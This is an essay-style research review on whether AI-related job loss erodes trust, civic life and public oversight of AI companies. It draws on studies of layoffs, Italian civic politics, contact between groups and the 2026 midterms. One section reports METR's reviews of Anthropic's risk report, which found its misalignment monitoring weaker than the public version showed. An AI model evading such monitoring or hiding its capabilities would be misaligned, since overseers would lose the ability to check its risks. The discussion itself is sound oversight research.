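The largest randomised trial gives only modest support to the idea that AI displaces shared work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which dozens of large firms gave randomly chosen office workers an AI assistant built into email, documents and meetings. Regular users spent roughly three hours a week less on email. Averaged over everyone offered the assistant, including those who didn't use it, the reduction was a little over an hour. Time in meetings did not change significantly. Less time on email need not mean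 less contact, because the assistant can summarise long threads and draft replies to the same people. The economists' explanation is that individuals can change their own habits quickly, while meetings change only when a whole group agrees. If so, larger effects on contact may come later.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 Procter & Gamble professionals to work on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Individuals with AI produced work about as good as that of pairs without it. Their ideas were also more balanced, whereas specialists working without AI tended to stay within their own field. Results like these might eventually lead companies to stop pairing specialists, which would remove a kind of contact that crosses professional lines.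 However, the experiment measured the quality of ideas from a short workshop and does not show that any company has done this.

There are signs that AI has begun to displace shared work among programmers. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann et al., 2024) compared open-source developers just above and just below the ranking cut-off for free access to an AI coding tool. Those with access did more coding and less project management, partly because they worked more on their own. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and included 53 interviews. Some said they now asked Claude questions they once asked colleagues, and some senior staff missed being asked. About half reported no change in how they collaborated. The respondents were unusually heavy users of AI at a company that sells it, so their experience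 may show where other workplaces are heading but is weak evidence about workplaces today.

Losing mentoring would matter most to the young people whom firms are already hiring less often. But junior employees usually take their questions to someone in the same team and profession, so losing those exchanges could slow learning and make work lonelier while doing little to reduce cross-cutting contact.

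So far, remote work has probably changed contact between coworkers more than AI has. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Remote Work on Collaboration among Information Workers*, analysed the emails, calls and meetings of about 61,000 Microsoft employees before and after the company moved them to remote work in 2020. The share of collaboration time they spent with colleagues outside their own group fell by about a quarter. AI can often help with the same jobs that people can do from home, so researchers who look only at AI could easily blame it for a loss of contact that began earlier.

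### How mixed are workplaces?

Losing a workplace reduces people's contact with opposing political views only if the workplace was politically mixed. The standard source for the view that workplaces are mixed is Mutz and Mondak (2006), *The Workplace as a Context for Cross-Cutting Political Discourse*. The study used national surveys that asked Americans whom they talked to about politics and whether they agreed. It found more conversation across political lines at work than in the other settings examined, including neighbourhoods and voluntary associations. Mutz and Mondak argue that this is because people choose their friends, and to some extent their neighbours and clubs, but have little say over who their coworkers are. People with more of this contact at work also knew more of the reasons behind views they rejected and were more tolerant of groups they disliked.

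The surveys cannot show that the conversations made people more tolerant, since tolerant people may be more willing to discuss politics with a colleague who disagrees. They also date mainly from the 1990s, and American politics has become more hostile since.

More recent research shows that people do sort themselves between employers by party, though not very strongly. Chinoy and Koenen (2024), in *Political Sorting in the US Labor Market*, matched voter files to online résumés for 34.5 million people. The co-workers of a Democrat or a Republican were 10% more likely to share that person's party than would be expected without sorting. If chance alone would make half of someone's colleagues fellow partisans, sorting raises the share to 55%, which still leaves many colleagues who don't share their party. In a survey experiment, the median partisan would give up about 3% of annual pay for a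 similar job at an employer whose politics suited them. Sorting could therefore increase as employers become more openly political.

Class is a bigger problem for the argument. *Firming Up Inequality* (Song et al., 2019) used American earnings records from 1978 to 2013 and found that about two-thirds of the rise in earnings inequality took place between firms, partly because highly paid people increasingly worked with one another. When a firm contracts out its cleaning, catering and security, many people who would once have been colleagues of its professional staff are no longer on its payroll. *Firm Turnover and the Return of Racial Establishment Segregation* (Ferguson and Koning, 2018) found that American workplaces were also more racially segregated than they had been a generation earlier.

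American workplaces still mix people by politics fairly well, but by income and race less well than they used to. The jobs most exposed to AI tend to employ graduates. In the Stanford data, no occupation in the least exposed fifth is more than 35% college-educated, while many of the exposed occupations consist mostly of graduates. People who lost these jobs would mainly lose contact with other graduates. Customer service and clerical work are also highly exposed, but they employ many people without degrees. If AI eventually replaced the workers in call centres and back offices as well as software teams, the loss of contact between classes would be greater than any in the data so far.

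### Trust and participation after a layoff

People who lose their jobs become less trusting on average, and the change can last. *(Dis)placing Trust* (Laurence, 2015) used a study that has followed people born in Britain in one week of 1958. Those who were made redundant or otherwise lost a job involuntarily between the ages of 33 and 50 were less likely to say that most people can be trusted. The difference lasted at least nine years after the job loss, when many would have found other work. It was larger among people to whom work mattered more.

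*Job Displacement and Social Participation over the Lifecourse* (Brand and Burgard, 2008) uses more than 45 years of data on people who graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957. Those who lost a job involuntarily during their prime earning years were less likely to take part in church groups, clubs, charities and other organisations for a long time afterwards. Those who lost one shortly before retirement showed no such decline. Most of the decline followed a single job loss, and later losses added little to it.

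Job loss was not close to random in either study. Employers choose whom to dismiss, and they may tend to choose people whose health or relationships were already getting worse. Interviewing the same people repeatedly reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Plant closures provide more convincing evidence because everyone at the plant loses their job. Kunze and Suppa (2017), in *Bowling Alone or Bowling at All?*, used closures to study unemployment in Germany and also found that it reduced social participation, with lasting effects for some activities.

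Together these studies make it fairly likely that involuntary job loss reduces social trust and civic activity. But the third link in the chain depends on lost contact being the cause, and people who are laid off also lose income and a recognised place in society, which could explain the decline instead.

### Income, status or contact?

Lost income does not seem to account for most of the effect. Brand and Burgard found that the economic and psychological decline after a layoff explained very little of the fall in participation. Laurence tested physical health, mental wellbeing and people's sense of control over their lives, and none of them accounted for the fall in trust. These results narrow the possible explanations, but they do not prove that lost contact is the cause. Surveys measure income and wellbeing imperfectly, so the studies may have missed some of their influence.

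The closest thing to a direct comparison goes against the contact explanation. *Experiences Matter* (Mewes and colleagues, 2021) compares the same Americans' answers across three waves of the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014. Social trust fell when people lost a job, became less satisfied with their income or lost confidence in political institutions. Changes in their social ties made no detectable difference. The survey measured those ties by time spent with relatives, neighbours and friends, which leaves out the more casual dealings people have at work with people unlike themselves. Still, the result weakens the case that replacing lost contact would restore trust.

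The evidence for status is stronger. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb studied unemployed Germans who reached retirement. They had no job to leave and gained no colleagues, so retiring hardly changed their daily lives, but their life satisfaction rose substantially. The likely reason is that people expect someone of working age, but not a pensioner, to have a job. The study measured life satisfaction, so it bears on trust only indirectly, but it fits Laurence's finding that job loss hurts trust most among people who care most about work.

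How the state treats people without work seems to affect trust too. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions. *The Basic Income Experiment 2017–2018 in Finland* (Kangas et al., 2019) reported that recipients rated their trust in other people at 6.8 out of 10, against 6.3 in the comparison group, and also had more trust in politicians and the courts. Most of the comparison group received benefits of similar size, but had to report to the authorities and look for work. The difference therefore probably came more from security and freedom from supervision than from extra money, and it appeared even though few recipients found jobs. However, only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, so the respondents in the two groups may have differed in other ways despite the random selection.

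Contact at work may still make people more tolerant, as Mutz and Mondak suggest, or teach them how to run a meeting, without making them more trusting in general. But if losing work reduces trust mainly through lost status, a programme that only brought unemployed people into contact with strangers would not address the main cause. Work that other people recognised as useful might do better, and so might benefits that come without humiliation.

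### Would losing work to AI resemble past layoffs?

The British and Wisconsin studies concern people who lost jobs in mid-career, whereas AI has so far mainly affected people in their early twenties who were never hired. No employer has betrayed these young people's trust, and they have no established working identity to lose. They may also have less to fall back on than someone laid off at 45, who keeps former colleagues, skills and a record of having been useful.

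For young people, recessions are a better comparison than layoffs. *Growing Up in a Recession* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2009) compared Americans who lived through a severe regional downturn between the ages of 18 and 25 with those who did not. The first group was more likely to think that success depends on luck, favoured more redistribution and had less confidence in public institutions, and these attitudes lasted. Gioino notes that the 13% loss of initial earnings among graduates of the most exposed majors is about what economists expect from graduating into a severe recession. The comparison is loose, because a recession also hurts parents, neighbours and public budgets. But a graduate who struggles while others prosper may find the reason harder to see than one who can blame a recession.

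Displacement on a much larger scale could have different effects. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy where more of the people around them were also out of work. If the harm comes from losing status, mass displacement might hurt each person less than an isolated layoff, especially if society stopped treating a job as the mark of a respectable adult. But people laid off in the past could usually find another job eventually, and those displaced by highly capable AI might not. They would also lose their leverage over governments and employers.

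*Marienthal* (1933), the classic study of a whole community out of work, found that people withdrew from public life. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel studied the Austrian village of Marienthal in 1931 and 1932, after its one factory had closed. The villagers took less part in clubs and politics than before, even though they still had their neighbours, had far more free time, and faced little stigma because nearly everyone was unemployed. They also borrowed about half as many library books, although the library had stopped charging. They were very poor, and many had exhausted their benefits, so hardship may explain much of their withdrawal. No rich country with generous benefits has yet lost work on that scale.

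## Do trusting, well-connected societies hold power to account better?

Trusting, well-connected societies probably do hold power to account better on average, though the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests and the effect depends heavily on institutions. In Italy, voters in districts with stronger civic habits punished misbehaving politicians more than voters elsewhere. But in Germany's Weimar Republic, people joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more clubs and choirs. The outcome of attempts to oversee AI companies in 2026 depended mostly on who could see, understand and act on the evidence, and trust between citizens has little effect on that.

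### Putnam's Italian regions

The modern debate goes back to *Making Democracy Work* (1993), in which the political scientist Robert Putnam and two colleagues compared Italy's regional governments. Italy had set up most of them around 1970 with much the same structure and powers, so differences in their performance probably came from the societies they governed. The researchers scored each government on twelve measures, such as how promptly it passed a budget and how many day-care centres it opened. They also sent regional offices made-up requests for help, including one about training courses for a younger brother. Officials in Emilia-Romagna, in the north, replied quickly, while several southern regions never answered.

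Putnam's index of civic life combined newspaper readership, the number of sports and cultural clubs, turnout in referendums, and how rarely people voted for a named candidate on a party list. He included the last measure because people in much of the south cast such votes in return for favours. The index correlated with the performance scores at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. Putnam argued that civic life predicted good government better than wealth did, and he traced the difference to the self-governing towns of medieval northern Italy.

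There are only 20 regions, and most are either northern and civic or southern and less civic, so any other difference between north and south would produce a similar correlation. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow objected in 1996 that outside rulers had governed the south badly for centuries, so weak civic life there could result from bad government. Another problem is that Putnam's scores measure how well governments delivered services. A region could run good clinics because its officials were capable, even if voters had never held anyone to account.

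### Why people leave oversight to others

Oversight is a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they help provide it. Suppose a builder overcharges a town of 10,000 adults by 100,000 euros. Finding the fraud takes someone five evenings with the accounts, time that person values at 200 euros. If the town recovers the money, each adult gains 10 euros. The town gains 500 times what the work costs, but nobody gains enough to do it alone, and everybody would like a neighbour to take it on, a problem economists call free-riding.

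A residents' association with 500 members could pay someone to check the accounts if each member contributed 40 cents. People are more willing to pay if they expect others to pay too, and social trust helps create that expectation. Even with trust, some temptation to skip the fee remains, because a member who doesn't pay still gets the 10 euros. Associations also rely on loyalty and on members being embarrassed to face the treasurer if they haven't paid.

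Towns can also tax everyone and employ an auditor. Newspapers, courts and regulators similarly pay people to watch those in power. Citizens then mainly have to notice if the auditor stops auditing, and vote accordingly. A society with good paid watchers may therefore need less trust between citizens than one that relies on volunteers.

### Do more civic voters punish misbehaviour?

A corrupt politician can win votes with local favours, and a district that insists on honesty may lose a new road to a less demanding district. Nannicini, Stella and colleagues (2012) built a model of this problem in *Social Capital and Political Accountability* and tested it on Italian members of parliament. In the model, "civic" voters judge a politician by the welfare of the whole country, while "uncivic" voters judge by what their own region receives.

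Suppose a country has 12 regions with 100 voters each. If no voters are civic, a politician can win half the votes by satisfying 6 regions and ignoring the rest. If a quarter of voters in every region are civic and he has given up on them, he can win only 75 votes per region with favours, so he needs 8 regions. If 40% are civic, he needs 10. Favours for more regions cost more, so it becomes relatively cheaper to provide things that benefit everyone, and he has less left to keep for himself. Once civic voters are a majority, he can no longer win with favours. Voters then have to tolerate only enough self-enrichment to keep him from taking everything and giving up on re-election.

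The economists measured civic attitudes by blood donations per person, since Italians have no legal or financial incentive to give blood. Their first dataset has 5,755 records of deputies from parliaments elected between 1948 and 1987. Prosecutors at the time needed parliament's permission to pursue a criminal case against a member, and the press reported their requests widely. About 23% of deputies faced at least one request, and 14% faced one for a serious offence such as corruption, fraud or violence.

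In districts with above-median blood donation, deputies who faced a request lost about 9% of their personal votes at the next election, and those who faced one over a serious crime lost about 21%. In the other districts, neither kind of request had any effect. These estimates compare the same politicians across terms, which removes fixed differences between politicians, such as charm or family connections. The gap between the two kinds of district was statistically significant only for serious crimes.

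The second dataset covers 1994 to 2001 and uses a milder offence, missing votes in parliament without a legitimate reason. In more civic areas, a one-standard-deviation increase in absence reduced a member's chance of re-election in the same district by 11.8 percentage points, compared with an average re-election rate of 34%. In less civic areas, it slightly raised the chance. The results were less clear when the analysis used the full range of blood donation. Absence then went with a better chance of re-election even in districts with average civic engagement, and with a worse chance in the most civic ones.

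Two further results show how much depends on institutions. About a quarter of members in the later period came from closed party lists, which don't let voters choose between individual candidates. Among these members, Nannicini and colleagues found no significant link between civic attitudes and absence, or between absence and punishment at the polls. Civic voters apparently needed a way to act on their disapproval. When the economists accounted for newspaper circulation, the link between blood donation and criminal accusations shrank and lost statistical significance, so part of what looks like civic virtue may reflect better-informed voters. The link between blood donation and absence survived the same check.

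This is the best direct evidence that civic attitudes improve oversight, and it is good evidence about Italy, but it is not an experiment. The blood donation figures also date from 1995, after most of the elections they are used to explain. The economists defend using them by treating civic attitudes as very persistent, with roots in distant local history. But if these attitudes barely change in a century, a year of national service is unlikely to change them much, which weakens the case that it would strengthen oversight.

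### Clubs and the Nazi Party

Civic networks can also help people to destroy a democracy. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, counted the associations in 229 German towns and cities between the wars and compared them with how quickly residents joined the Nazi Party. Where association density was one standard deviation higher, people joined at least 15% faster. Party membership in turn predicted how well the Nazis did at elections. Many of the associations, such as bowling clubs, choirs and animal breeders' groups, had no obvious political purpose.

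A likely explanation is that clubs spread whatever ideas their members bring to them. Members of a choir may listen more readily to a recruiter who sings with them than to a stranger with a leaflet. The same ties could also support a campaign to inspect the town's accounts. So civic capacity makes a population better at pursuing its aims, whether it wants to oversee its government or end elections.

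The link was much weaker in parts of Germany with stable governments. Within Prussia, which held about three-fifths of the country's people, it was small and statistically insignificant, while in the less stable states outside Prussia it was highly significant, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Satyanath and colleagues conclude that the effect of dense networks depends on the political setting. This is plausible, although Prussia differed from the other states in more than stability. A coalition led by Social Democrats governed it for nearly all of 1920 to 1932. Stable government may have limited what Nazi recruiters could do with local clubs, but it did not stop the national chancellor from removing the coalition by emergency decree.

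Like the Italian study, this one compares places that differed in many ways, and it measures associations rather than trust. The two studies suggest that a programme which builds networks would do most for oversight where elections and courts already work, and could be dangerous where they are failing. People who propose service as a remedy for democratic decline tend to have places with failing institutions in mind.

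### Distrust creates demand for rules

Distrustful populations seem to want more control over powerful companies, which suggests that trust is not necessary for oversight. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), the economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer compared survey answers across countries and found that people who trust others less want more government regulation, even where they believe that officials are corrupt.

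The economists explain this with a model in which people can grow up to be considerate or to harm others for profit, for instance by selling dangerous goods. Voters see little need for rules when most people are considerate, but when many are not, voters prefer even corrupt regulators to unrestrained businesses. Heavy, corruptly enforced rules then make it less profitable to be considerate, so fewer people choose to be. A country can settle into either pattern and stay there.

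Demand for regulation is only part of oversight. In the model's distrustful countries, citizens get plenty of rules, but officials sell exemptions from them. For AI, this suggests that falling trust might leave public pressure on developers intact, or even increase it, while making the agencies that respond to it worse. A survey showing strong support for AI regulation would not reveal that decline.

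### Scepticism in the right place

Some political scientists think that trying to increase trust is a mistake. In *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022), Pippa Norris argues that trust is useful when it matches how trustworthy an institution is, and that blind faith and blanket cynicism are both errors. Suppose 10 out of 100 company safety reports are misleading. A reader who believes all of them is misled by 10, and a reader who believes none rejects 90 sound ones. Raising or lowering trust in general makes one of these errors less common and the other more common, so overseers need a way to tell which reports are misleading.

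This argument is mainly about institutional trust. It is compatible with social trust, because people can rely on their neighbours while doubting a company or a ministry. That combination is probably the best one for oversight. Evidence that conscription lowered confidence in the state would therefore not be enough to show that it harmed oversight.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, replied to a detailed list of complaints by a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei said that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face severe criticism almost every day. He conceded that some items on the list were mistakes, and said that the public benefits from people whose job is to scrutinise AI companies. Paying such people is another way around free-riding, and it works even if most citizens never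 read the criticism.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, applies similar reasoning to her own profession in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie. But she argues that they should not also have to trust an evaluator's judgment on hard scientific questions, so evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers could then form their own view and notice if a company had hired a friendly evaluator. She concedes that limited staff and commercial secrets make full openness impossible.

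### The November 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 gave voters a chance to put pressure on AI companies and gave the companies a chance to resist it. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

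Leading the Future did badly. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) writes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won every safe race, but most of their money in competitive races went to losers. By Gage's count, all 11 candidates targeted by two groups hostile to the industry lost, though this may reflect the groups' choice of races as much as voters' views on AI.

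The results are weak evidence that voters were punishing the industry, because Democrats won almost everywhere. Most Republicans whom AI money supported lost, whichever side the money came from. Hashim (2026) judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, is also hard to interpret. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supports regulation and campaigned on AI safety.

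Elections can also influence politicians by changing what they fear. Hashim expects members of Congress to worry less about Leading the Future after its losses, and thinks a law requiring tests and approval for the most powerful models now has a much better chance. Democrats were heading for as many as 56 Senate seats. Even with 56, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump would still have to sign the bill. So far, the elections have changed expectations but not the companies' duties under federal law.

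Two features of the campaign complicate the argument that oversight depends on trust. Only about a third of American adults say that most people can be trusted, according to the Pew Research Center, yet AI regulation became a prominent campaign issue and local voters acted against data centres. Large donors also funded much of the organised pressure for safety. Gage puts spending by groups that favour safeguards or oppose the industry at $44.4 million, against $27.9 million on the other side. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, helped to pay for the campaign to regulate the industry. Someone who thinks citizens need strong associations could object that this arrangement is fragile, since Anthropic could stop paying if its interests changed.

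### METR and Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. Hardly anyone outside the company could check that judgment, though METR was one of the few organisations able to try.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to pose a greater one. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.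 A sceptical reader of the public report could have suspected this but could not have confirmed it.

METR's reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have cut any part of their review or blocked it altogether. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes in wording and method. This is to Anthropic's credit, but a company that can veto reviews may block a seriously damaging one, and the public might never find out.

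METR's access then improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It wrote that evaluators need expertise as well as independence, which includes owning no shares in the company. METR used the wider access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had published everything it wrote when it had less access. This time it learned more but could show readers less of the basis for its conclusions.

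Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can be a real check, arguing that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that rules for financial auditors would treat many such ties as conflicts of interest. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings is some evidence of independence. Still, being well connected helps citizens act together against a powerful company, but it also makes the company's watchers easier to influence when their ties are to the company itself.

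### What trust cannot supply

The model of Italian voters assumes that everyone can see what politicians do, but the public often can't see what AI companies do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from the same risk report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even citizens who trusted one another completely would have needed an insider or an evaluator to tell them this.

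Elected representatives have a similar problem with technical skill. A Senate subcommittee called METR's president, Chris Painter, as a witness at its September hearing on attacks by AI agents. He told the senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Governments can hire their own specialists, and citizens' assemblies give ordinary people expert briefings, but both draw on a small pool of people who understand these systems. Trust can make citizens more willing to pay for such expertise or accept its findings, but it cannot help them judge whether a test of an AI model was any good.

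METR lacks a regulator's legal powers. Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisor away. State attorneys general don't need a company's invitation either. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, using New Mexico's earlier case against Meta as a template (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Like California's attorney general after the Hugging Face break-in, they could act under existing state laws, though citizens may need to organise to stop companies from getting Congress to override those laws.

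Citizens and institutions both have little time for oversight. Anthropic's report is 186 pages long, which takes about nine hours to read at three minutes a page, and it covers only one company over a few months. METR's November review covered models from mid-July, nearly four months earlier. Americans will next elect a new Congress in November 2028.

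## When does contact between groups change attitudes?

Bringing people from different groups together usually makes them a little less prejudiced. In the most reliable experiments, the average effect is about 0.1 standard deviations. People often warm more to those they met than to the rest of the group, which is a problem for the argument that shared institutions help preserve democratic oversight. A workplace or a service corps introduces someone to perhaps a few dozen people, but holding a government or an AI company to account means cooperating with thousands of strangers.

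### Allport's conditions and the rival view

The contact hypothesis comes from the American psychologist Gordon Allport. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), he drew on studies suggesting that white Americans became less prejudiced where housing and workplaces desegregated. He did not think that just any contact would do. He expected prejudice to fall when:

- the groups have equal status within the shared setting;
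- they have a common goal, such as winning a match;
- they have to cooperate to reach it; and
- the law, local custom or people in authority support the contact.

A firm whose managers mostly come from one ethnic group and whose cleaners come from another fails Allport's first condition, equal status. Allport warned that where contact stayed casual, the result would be "the more contact the more trouble" (quoted in Paluck, Green and Green, 2019, *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated*).

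The sociologist Herbert Blumer took a more pessimistic view in 1958, which *Intergroup Contact and Nation Building* (Cáceres-Delpiano, De Moragas and colleagues, 2020) calls the conflict hypothesis. On this view, more contact means more competition for limited resources, which leads members of each group to distrust the other group and stick together. In an American experiment, the political scientist Ryan Enos arranged for Spanish speakers to wait at randomly chosen commuter stations. Non-Hispanic passengers who saw them but never dealt with them became more prejudiced. This result fits the conflict hypothesis, but it fits Allport's warning about casual contact equally well.

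### Why the estimates have shrunk

*A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006) settled the question for many psychologists. In it, Pettigrew and Tropp averaged the results of 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. People with more contact were less prejudiced by 0.43 standard deviations on average. The two researchers concluded that the improvement typically extended beyond the people met to their whole group, and that Allport's conditions helped but were not essential.

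Only 5% of the studies assigned contact at random, which weakens this evidence. Most were surveys, which are open to selection bias because tolerant people may seek out more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp checked for this bias and did not think it explained their result.

Paluck, Green and Green used stricter criteria. They found 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. The average effect was 0.39 SD, close to the earlier figure, and 24 of the 27 comparisons pointed towards less prejudice.

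The 27 studies leave out much of what matters for oversight. Thirteen tested college students, and 19 took place in the United States. Eleven concerned race or ethnicity, and none of those included anyone over 25. None of the 27 concerned class or political party. Contact reduced prejudice most towards people with disabilities, while the average effect for ethnic, racial, religious and immigrant groups was smaller, at 0.25 SD.

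Larger studies also tended to find smaller effects, which suggests that some weaker results were never published. A trial with 50 people in each group needs an effect of about 0.4 SD to reach statistical significance, while a trial with 1,000 in each group needs only about 0.09 SD. If researchers and journals favour significant results, the small trials that get published will mostly show large effects even when the true effect is small. In three of the 27 studies, researchers had registered their analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the most favourable result later. The average effect in those three was 0.016 SD, which is close to zero. Three studies are too few to settle the question, but others soon followed.

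In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, Matt Lowe (2025) pooled 41 preregistered experiments, counting only the main outcomes the researchers had named in advance. The experiments covered 39,623 people in 23 countries, and in about half of them the average participant was over 25. Compared with similar activities that involved less mixing or none, contact improved attitudes and behaviour by 0.08 standard deviations (SD), enough to raise the share of people answering yes to a question from 50% to 54%. Programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, had an effect of 0.13 SD compared with no programme. Lowe expects roughly a quarter of future programmes to make relations worse.

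Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, is more optimistic. Across 61 papers on randomised, face-to-face contact, the average effect was 0.29 SD, and only 8 of 209 measured effects were significantly negative. But the average among registered studies was 0.15 SD, close to Lowe's 0.13 SD for combined programmes, which Clochard's average also includes. Effects also tended to be smaller among adults over 25. Anyone planning a new programme for adults should therefore expect an effect of about 0.1 to 0.15 SD, well below the older averages.

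### How much do Allport's conditions matter?

Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee a large effect. In Lowe's data, the 14 face-to-face experiments that met them all had slightly smaller effects than the rest. Clochard asked outside raters to judge how well each experiment met the conditions, and found smaller effects where the raters saw stronger common goals. These comparisons are weak evidence because the experiments also differed in country, length and the kind of prejudice involved.

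Experiments that randomly vary one condition are more convincing, and they tend to support Allport. In Mexico, supporters of opposing parties worked in pairs on a ten-minute online task. Some pairs learned that both partners' answers would count towards their reward, and others learned that only one partner's would. Both arrangements made people more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only in pairs where both partners' answers counted. In an Indian factory, working alongside Muslims improved Hindus' attitudes towards them only when the tasks required close coordination.

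The largest effects in Lowe's review came from online contact, usually text chats between political opponents. In one experiment, Democrats and Republicans who discussed the 2020 election with each other were 0.36 SD less hostile to the other party three days later than people who had written an essay about it alone. Online participants may be more inclined to give the answers they think researchers want, and three days is a short follow-up. Still, a chat costs far less than a year of service, so supporters of service need to show that it achieves something a chat cannot.

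### Football, cricket and computer classes

Three field experiments show in more detail what contact changes. Salma Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, reports an experiment with Christians whom the armed group Islamic State had driven from their homes in 2014. Many believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa recruited amateur Christian teams in two northern cities for two-month football leagues and randomly assigned each team three extra players who were either all Muslim or all Christian. The Muslim players had also fled Islamic State, and local Christian leaders endorsed the leagues, so the setting came close to meeting all of Allport's conditions.

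Within football, Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely than other Christian players to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to be willing to join a mixed team the next season. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. Some of that last difference may reflect teammates staying together, although 15% of the mixed teams had since recruited Muslims from elsewhere.

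Mousa found no detectable change in behaviour off the pitch. The players with Muslim teammates were no more likely to use a restaurant voucher in mostly Muslim Mosul, attend a mixed dinner, or give their one-dollar survey payment to a charity serving both faiths. They were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslim civilians just as much for Christian suffering. They were more likely to agree that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary, but this belief did not detectably change how they treated Muslim strangers. The test was somewhat harsh, since voting for a prize takes no effort, while using the voucher meant a 40-minute drive to Mosul. With only about 40 teams, the experiment could also have missed modest effects.

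Lowe's *Types of Contact* (2021) compared the effects of having teammates and opponents from other castes in Indian cricket leagues. Lowe randomly assigned men from different castes to single-caste teams, mixed teams or no team, and also drew their opponents at random. When choosing players for a future match, men whose teammates had all come from other castes picked about 50% more other-caste players. Mixed teams also led to more friendships across caste lines and more efficient trade. Playing against other castes generally had the opposite effect, though these estimates are imprecise. Allport's and Blumer's accounts could therefore both hold, Allport's for teammates and Blumer's for opponents.

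Lowe also paid some players for their own performance and others for their team's. This made little difference to the benefits of having teammates from other castes, even though individual pay made teammates compete for money while they were trying to win matches together.

In northern Nigeria, mixed classes seem to have prevented harm without creating goodwill. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren (2018) randomly assigned low-income Christian and Muslim men to 16 weeks of computer training in mixed or single-religion classes, or to no class. Within the mixed classes, they also randomly chose whether a man's study partner shared his religion, according to Lowe's 2024 draft of the review. Mixed classes did not reduce prejudice, but men from these classes discriminated less than men from single-religion ones.

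Scacco and Warren measured discrimination with a dictator game, in which a player decides how to divide a sum of money between himself and someone else. Suppose, with invented amounts, that men who took no class give 40 coins to a man of their own religion and 35 to a man of the other, while men who took a single-religion class give 50 and 38. The men who took the class are more generous to both, but the gap is 12 coins instead of 5. Scacco and Warren found this pattern four to six weeks after the course, and suggest that the men in single-religion classes had bonded with their own group.

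That does not appear to be typical, though if it were, a society that replaced mixed workplaces with clubs for people of one background could become friendlier and more divided at once. Five of the experiments in Lowe's review compared contact within a group with no contact, and the average effect on relations between groups was 0.03 SD, with a margin of error that includes both modest harm and modest benefit.

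### Attitudes and behaviour can move apart

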